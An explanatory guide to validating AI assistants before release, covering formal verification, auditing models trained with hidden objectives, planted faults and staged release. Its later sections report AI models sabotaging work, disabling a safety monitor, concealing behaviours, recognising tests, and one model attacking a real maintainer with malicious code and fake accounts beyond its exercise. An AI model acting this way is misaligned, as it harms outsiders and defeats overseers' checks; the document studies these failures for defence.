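The image properties also cover much less than the aircraft ones, because each concerns only one photograph and the pictures very close to it. A proof for 127 photographs doesn't guarantee anything about the next one, so a team that wants to know how often its classifier resists small changes still has to estimate the rate from a sample. For one classifier in the competition, which had an accuracy of 83.5% on unaltered pictures, the verifier could prove that small changes would not affect a correct classification for 66% of 10,000 test pictures. It ran out of time on another 6.6%.

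#### When the verifier is wrong

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists depends on the verifier being correct. The organisers gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Ladner and colleagues warn that these questions may not expose a faulty verifier, because the designers had removed most of the questions that had counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties in other groups, so its 200 reported proofs are weak evidence that transformers have become easy to verify.

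Developers built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent. It received no penalties, which is a good test result but does not prove that the tool is sound. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as the kernel of a proof assistant does.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers. An input very close to the boundary of a property may therefore violate it on one machine and satisfy it on another, so a team should ask for a proof that the property holds with some margin.

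### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes how the classifier makes its decision and then certifies the changed version, which avoids analysing the network's layers. To label a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed label cannot change if the picture moves by less than

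R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the distance moved is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. A distance of 1 could mean changing one colour value by its full range, or a thousand values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

The proof works because the noise around a picture largely overlaps with the noise around a slightly altered one. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the picture moves by a distance d, then even the worst classifier consistent with p_A still gives the top label with probability

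Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Nothing in this argument depends on how the original classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture receive the label "cat". By the rule of three, p_A is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the radius R is 0.5 × 3.43, or about 1.7. Up to one such certificate in twenty could be wrong. Raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces the radius only to 1.6, so the tester can use the stricter level with little loss. Using 100,000 copies at 95% confidence would increase the radius only to 2.0.

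The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 67% of ImageNet photographs with light noise, and they could certify 49% to a radius of 0.5. With the heavier noise they needed for a radius of 3, accuracy fell to 44%, and they could certify only 12%.

### Two obstacles with language models

The first obstacle is the number of possible inputs and the complexity of the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input in the worst case. For prompts of 50 tokens, that could mean 10²⁵⁰ queries. A verifier that uses the weights doesn't have to try every input, but it must bound the possible values at every step of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input,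 then apply a function called softmax. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), these steps make transformers harder to verify than classic networks. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 100,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers.

Recent work on larger language models proves much narrower statements. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a verification at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The property was that the model closes quotation marks correctly on a declared set of prompts. The researchers verified a component they had constructed, rather than the mechanism the original model used, and they report a counterexample outside the declared set.

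*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) can handle models with up to 70 billion parameters by considering one prompt at a time. The program explores possible replies in order of probability and checks each complete one. Suppose the replies it has found acceptable have a total probability of 60%, those it has found unacceptable have 5%, and the rest are unresolved. If the checker is correct, the model's failure probability on this prompt is certain to be between 5% and 40%. Exploring more replies narrows the range.

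This guarantee is more useful for showing that a prompt is risky than for showing that it is safe. If each token of a 200-token reply had a probability of 90%, the whole reply would have a probability of less than one in a billion. The program would have to examine an enormous number of such replies to show that nearly all are acceptable, but a few likely bad replies can show that a prompt is risky. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore emphasise risky prompts, and they certified up to 7.6 times as many of them as a sampling-based method did.

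The second obstacle, which unlimited computing power would not remove, is that a verifier needs a mathematical definition of the property, and nobody has one for "harmless reply". For images, researchers rely on the fact that changing each pixel slightly doesn't change what the picture shows. Text has no comparable measure of closeness, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Even "never disclose another customer's address" is hard to define. A program can search replies for any address in the database, but it would miss a description such as "she lives in the blue house opposite the station".

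### Guaranteed safe AI

Despite these obstacles, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeking guarantees for much more capable systems by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm.

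They mainly argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence in the most dangerous systems. Testers may miss failures that an attacker will find. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users still got around its precautions within a day. A developer might also have planted a hidden trigger that testing would almost certainly miss, or a system might detect the test and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers reduced the rate to below 0.4% after they understood the theory better.

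The argument against relying only on tests is strong and agrees with what Butler and Finelli found for aircraft software. The bridge comparison is less convincing evidence that the proposal will work, because engineers can describe the loads on a bridge with a few equations, but nobody can yet do that for the effects of a conversation.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to model systems such as the human body in enough detail to prove that an AI's actions won't harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They want a cautious world model, which includes more possible effects than will really occur, and they acknowledge that harm is hard to define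 formally. But a cautious model of a complicated situation may include so many possible harms that no useful system could be proved safe.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked at the time, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The competition includes much smaller examples with the same three components. In one group of questions, a network with at most a few thousand parameters has to certify that a controlled machine will stay within safe limits starting from any state in a bounded region. The world model is a set of equations that describe the machine's motion using two to six quantities. Three verifiers settled all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six.

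Another group illustrates Dickson's objection. Its controller flies a small drone, but the world model is a neural network trained to approximate how the drone moves. Two verifiers settled all 80 questions about whether the controller keeps the drone stable. Their proofs apply only to the approximation, so an engineer still has to measure how closely a real drone follows it.

### Verifying a small part

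A more practical option for most teams is to prove a property of a smaller component and leave the language model unverified. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for large language models already concern things like the surrounding software or the model's recorded actions, rather than the model's own worst-case behavior.

One such component is a filter that screens messages. The sentence filters in the competition table have only 4,000 parameters, and some are meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. For each case, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them the same way, and found the smallest box containing the results. The verifier then tried to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in that box, but found a counterexample in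 662 of 1,080 cases (61%).

Neither a counterexample nor a proof applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. Even if the verifier proves the property, a customer may word the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with larger toxic-text filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They verified only the last step, which multiplies each of the model's final internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two numbers, the first between 0.5 and 1 with a weight of 2, and the second between 0 and 0.8 with a weight of −1. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, so a filter that blocks every score above 0 will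 block every combination of values in these ranges. Interval bounds are exact here because each number appears only once in the sum.

All three filters failed for every set of boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew around known toxic examples. The researchers could not convert the failing points back into prompts, so it isn't clear that anyone could exploit them. Passing would not have been very reassuring either, because for the Llama filter, a single box drawn around thousands of toxic examples contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

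The team can get a much stronger guarantee from ordinary code that controls what the assistant can do. For example, the earlier proof about the refund program holds whatever the assistant outputs, and still holds when the team replaces the model. Vertex-Softmax mentions similar tools, such as AgentSpec, that enforce explicit rules on an agent's actions.

The assistant's text is harder to control. The team could require the assistant to discuss refunds only by choosing from approved sentences, with ordinary code filling in the details from the order record. This would make conversations less natural. The assistant might also still write "don't worry, you'll get your money back" elsewhere in the reply, so the team would still have to estimate how often that happens.

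## Testing the validation and deciding when to stop

Suppose the team has read its samples, graded a month of conversations and searched for two weeks without finding a late refund promise. As with individual readers, this result means little until the team has measured how often the whole procedure finds known failures.

Say a colleague prepares 20 versions of the assistant with one fault each, mixes in some unaltered copies, and has the team run the same procedure on all of them. If the team finds 17 of the 20 faults, the procedure's sensitivity is about 85%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 97%. If the team again starts from a 50% suspicion, a clean result lowers it to 13% at a sensitivity of 85%, but only to 28% at 62%. The team needs the unaltered copies to measure how often the procedure raises false alarms, because a team that suspected every version would find all 20 faults.

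### Planting faults in a program

Software engineers have long tested their tests in this way. In mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, a tool makes one small change to a program and reruns the tests. If no test fails, the tests cannot detect that change. The refund program, which pays the full price up to day 30 and nothing afterwards, allows four simple changes.

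| Change to the program | When the result differs | Tests at 10 and 60 days | Tests at 30 and 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing within the limit | Day 30 or earlier | Caught | Caught |
| Pay the price after the limit | Day 31 or later | Caught | Caught |
| Replace "days ≤ 30" with "days < 30" | Day 30 only | Missed | Caught |
| Replace "days ≤ 30" with "days ≤ 31" | Day 31 only | Missed | Caught |

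Both pairs of tests pass on the correct program, so only the planted faults show that one pair is better. Some planted changes don't affect the program's behavior. If the number of days is always whole, "days < 31" means the same as "days ≤ 30", so no test can or should catch a change from one to the other. Someone has to remove these changes before calculating the share of faults caught.

Mutation testing relies on the assumption that tests good enough to catch small changes will also catch most larger faults. This is plausible for a short program but much less certain for a language model, where nobody can introduce a fault by editing a line of code.

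### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers instead train a model to have a particular fault and call it a model organism, after the laboratory animals biologists study. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know what it was to investigate. Three found it. But a team that has learned the answer can't be tested on the same model again, and four teams are too few to compare methods of investigation.

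In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. It built three of them:

- An investigator, which could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity, took on the same hidden objective. It succeeded in 13% of runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.
- An evaluation agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
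- A broad search agent, which held hundreds of conversations without being told what to look for, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Four independent runs with a 13% success rate would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Pooling many runs did no better than that, probably because the runs tended to fail together or because the right answer was overlooked among the wrong ones. Anthropic did find that single investigators fixated on their early guesses. It also developed and tested the investigator on the same model, so both percentages may be too high for other models.

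The result of 7 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. That result also depended on people reviewing the large set of suspicious transcripts the agent delivered.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection that makes it possible to compare tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each model on either example conversations showing the behaviour or invented documents describing it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

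An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the rate was no better than with chat alone, partly because the agent didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs.

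Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 22.3% with one that altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, because the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

The way the researchers planted the fault affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped on the easiest group but made results slightly worse on both groups with stronger concealment.

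A developer who had tested only the easiest group would therefore have recommended tools that fail on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group future models will resemble. Their success rates also measure only sensitivity, because every model had a planted behaviour that the agent was asked to find. They don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

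### Testing the whole audit

A validation procedure can uncover the evidence and still lead to the wrong verdict. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic applies to new models before release. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which model was which had two hours to judge them.

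The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many with milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

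The support team can easily make the same mistake if it reports only an average quality score. It should plant faults at the start of the procedure and count a fault as found only if the person who decides on the release learns of it.

Treutlein and colleagues stress that their saboteurs made no effort to hide. The sample is also small. Someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would get all five right about 3% of the time. The test is good evidence that the audit can catch blatant sabotage, but it provides little evidence about whether the audit can catch subtle sabotage.

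### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults can be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each given extra training on one narrow subject. An agent could usually identify the subject by comparing a model's internal activity with that of the original model, even on unrelated text. A fault that arises in ordinary training, among millions of varied examples, would probably leave a much weaker trace.

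In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects the detection of planted quirks. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. The quirks still differed greatly in how easily four interpretability tools could detect them. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal training, which is the most realistic method, often made it harder to detect. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

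Planting a fault can also damage the model, which makes the fault artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models trained to use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and when an auditor asked one for its reasons, it gave none. After the researchers retrained the models more gently, their general ability recovered, and one interpretability tool became better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most.

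A planted-fault score can be too high or too low, so a team can't get the true sensitivity by subtracting something from it, but the team can make the planted faults more realistic. The best source is the assistant's own history. If an earlier version counted the 30 days from dispatch, and a customer's complaint revealed the mistake, the team can run today's procedure on that version and see whether it finds the fault without the complaint. Nobody designed that fault to be found, but somebody did eventually notice it, and faults that nobody has noticed may be harder to detect.

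The team should also vary how often a planted fault appears. A procedure that finds every fault affecting one conversation in 100 may find almost none affecting one in 10,000, so a single sensitivity figure for both would be misleading.

### Estimating how many failures two searches missed

The team can learn something about natural failures, without planting any, by having two people search independently for distinct kinds of failure. Suppose one finds 30 kinds and the other finds 20, with 12 in common.

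| | Second search found it | Second search missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search found it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| First search missed it | 8 | 12 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The second search found 12 of the 30 failures that the first had found, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, and it found 20, there must be 20 / 0.4 = 50 in all. In general,

total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

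Together the searches found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 failures, which leaves 12 unseen. Biologists call this method capture-recapture, because they use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and a standard 95% interval for the unseen failures runs from about 4 to 31.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, but half show up only in the order record, which neither searcher opens. The searches could still find 30 and 20 kinds, with 12 in common, all from the 50 that are visible without the record. The formula would then estimate 50 kinds in total, with 12 still unseen, when 62 are actually unseen. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some failures are easy for both searchers to find and others are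 hard for both. The easy ones make up most of the overlap, which makes each search look more thorough than it is.

The formula instead gives too high a total if the second searcher knows what the first found and looks elsewhere. The overlap might then fall to 4, and the formula would give 150. The second searcher therefore must not know what the first found. The searches should also differ as much as possible, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems. For instance, a person could read order records while a program generates requests. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

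Agreement between searches can prove little, as a real case shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems because tests that were supposed to be isolated were connected to the internet. An agent's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

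The formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 incidents in total, which would mean none were missed. But a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also designed the wider scan after it knew about the four. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so an incident that left no such signs would not have reached the second stage. The wider scan is good evidence that there were not dozens more incidents like these, but weaker evidence that there was not a fifth.

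### When a test differs from real use

All of this measures whether a procedure finds failures that occur during the test. As with Petri's audits, a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, in which case even a perfect grader would miss failures that don't occur during the test.

Two tests may also give different results. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

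Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation to find out whether the model had simply been mistaken. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the attack.

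With about four statements added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they called the attack harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

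An evaluator who relied on questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 could recognize that it shouldn't attack, which was true in a sense. For the support team, this means that asking the assistant whether it may promise a refund after 45 days doesn't replace testing how it responds to a customer who wants one.

#### Why the newer models' results are hard to read

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Judging by these rates alone, Anthropic's newer models seem much safer than Mythos 5.

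That may be true, but the newer models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not determine how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had treated them as real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such misbehaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

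GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning for holding back differed. GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5.5's was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were removed, so a team that gets a clean result should read some of the transcripts to find out why nothing happened.

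Building tests from real messages helps, as it did in OpenAI's replays. Once the assistant is in use, the team can check directly whether the tests match reality. If the assistant promises late refunds in one in 5,000 test conversations but one in 1,000 comparable live conversations, the tests are missing something.

### Matching methods to claims

The methods support different claims, and no single one is enough for a release. The costs below are for the support team.

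| Method | Claim it can support | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | The failure rate is below a stated limit | 15 hours for 300 conversations | Readers overlook failures, or traffic changes |
| Reading a varied sample | These kinds of failure exist | A few days | Rare kinds never appear |
| Property checks | The generated requests caused no detectable violation | Writing the rules and the generator | Consistent mistakes pass |
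| Proof about ordinary code | The code can't break the stated rule | Reading the theorem carefully | The theorem leaves something out |
| Verifying a small network | The property holds throughout a stated region | Defining the region and the property | Real inputs fall outside the region |
| Automated grading | How often a common failure occurs | 25 hours to label 500 conversations | False flags outnumber rare failures |
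| Replaying past conversations | Roughly how often a new model will fail | Building a faithful replay | The replay differs from the live service |
| Searching for failures | The failure can happen | Confirming each find | People read a weak search as reassurance |
| Rare-event estimation | The rough rate of a known, rare failure | Thousands of runs and a check on the method | The estimate is far too low |
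| Planting faults | The procedure finds faults like these | Repeating the whole procedure | Natural faults are harder to find |
| Staged release | How often the assistant has failed so far in use | Harm to some customers | Later customers behave differently |

The team should decide what it needs to know about each failure before choosing methods. It must tolerate no disclosure of a customer's address, so it should release the assistant only if ordinary code prevents the assistant from fetching other customers' records, someone has proved this code correct or tested it thoroughly, and a determined search has failed to find a way around it.

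Late refund promises are different, because the company can pay for them. Suppose that each costs £40 and that the assistant saves £200,000 a month. The assistant would stop being worthwhile at 5,000 late promises a month, or one conversation in 200. If planted transcripts show that readers catch 80% of late promises, the team must read

3 / (0.8 × 0.005) = 750

random conversations without finding one to show that the rate is below this limit. That takes about 38 hours. Once the team has done it, reading thousands more would give a more precise rate but would be unlikely to change the decision, so it can stop. The customers' annoyance also counts, and might justify a stricter limit than the money alone suggests.

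An assistant that makes a late promise in one conversation in 1,000 is well within the limit, but it has a 45% chance of failing this test because a single flagged promise is enough to fail it. Reading 450 more conversations after a failure, and passing the assistant if they are clean, would raise the chance of passing an assistant right at the limit from 5% to about 7%. With unlimited retests, a pass would mean very little. A better plan is to commit in advance to reading 1,200 conversations and accepting at most one late promise. This takes 60 hours, keeps the chance of passing an assistant right at the limit at 5%, and passes the one-in-1,000 assistant about 75% of the time.

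### Releasing in stages

Even a well-tested assistant will meet customers unlike those in the test, so the team should at first limit how many people it can harm. Staff might begin by approving every reply, then let the assistant answer 1% of conversations by itself for a month, then 10%, and then all of them. The team should choose the 1% at random, because if it picks simple enquiries, it will learn little about the rest.

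In the 1% stage, the assistant handles 10,000 conversations. If it makes one late promise in 1,000, the grader for late promises, which has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would flag about 109 conversations. Reading them all takes five and a half hours and should turn up about nine real late promises. If none were real, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 3 / (0.9 × 10,000), or one in 3,000. This stage is more informative than the 60 hours of reading, but the failures it finds harm real customers. It is also likely to underestimate fraud, because fraudsters need time to discover what works and tell one another.

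At full traffic, the grader would flag about 363 conversations a day, of which 30 are real failures. If late promises doubled, it would flag 30 more a day. The daily count varies by about 19 by chance, so one day's figure would not reliably reveal the change. Over a week, the increase would be 210 against a chance variation of about 50, which is easy to detect. Besides reading its random sample of passed conversations, the team should add a few known failures to the grader's input each week to confirm that it still catches them.

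The monitor should check the assistant's actions against the order record rather than rely on the assistant's account of them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in one of the earlier break-ins, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

The team should write down its conditions for withdrawal before launch, when nobody is yet defending a running product:

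- After one confirmed disclosure of an address, switch the assistant off until engineers have found the cause.
- If the estimated rate of late promises passes one in 200 in any week, go back to staff approving every reply.
- If the grader misses more of the known failures than it did in testing, stop expanding and treat its recent clean results as unknown.
- When engineers change the model, the instructions or the refund policy, rerun the tests and return to the 1% stage.

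The team must also be able to withdraw the assistant in practice. If the company has dismissed the staff who used to answer these messages, the team will be under pressure to keep a failing assistant running. The team should keep enough of those staff to handle the messages, practise switching back to them once before launch, and decide in advance who pays customers the assistant has already made promises to.
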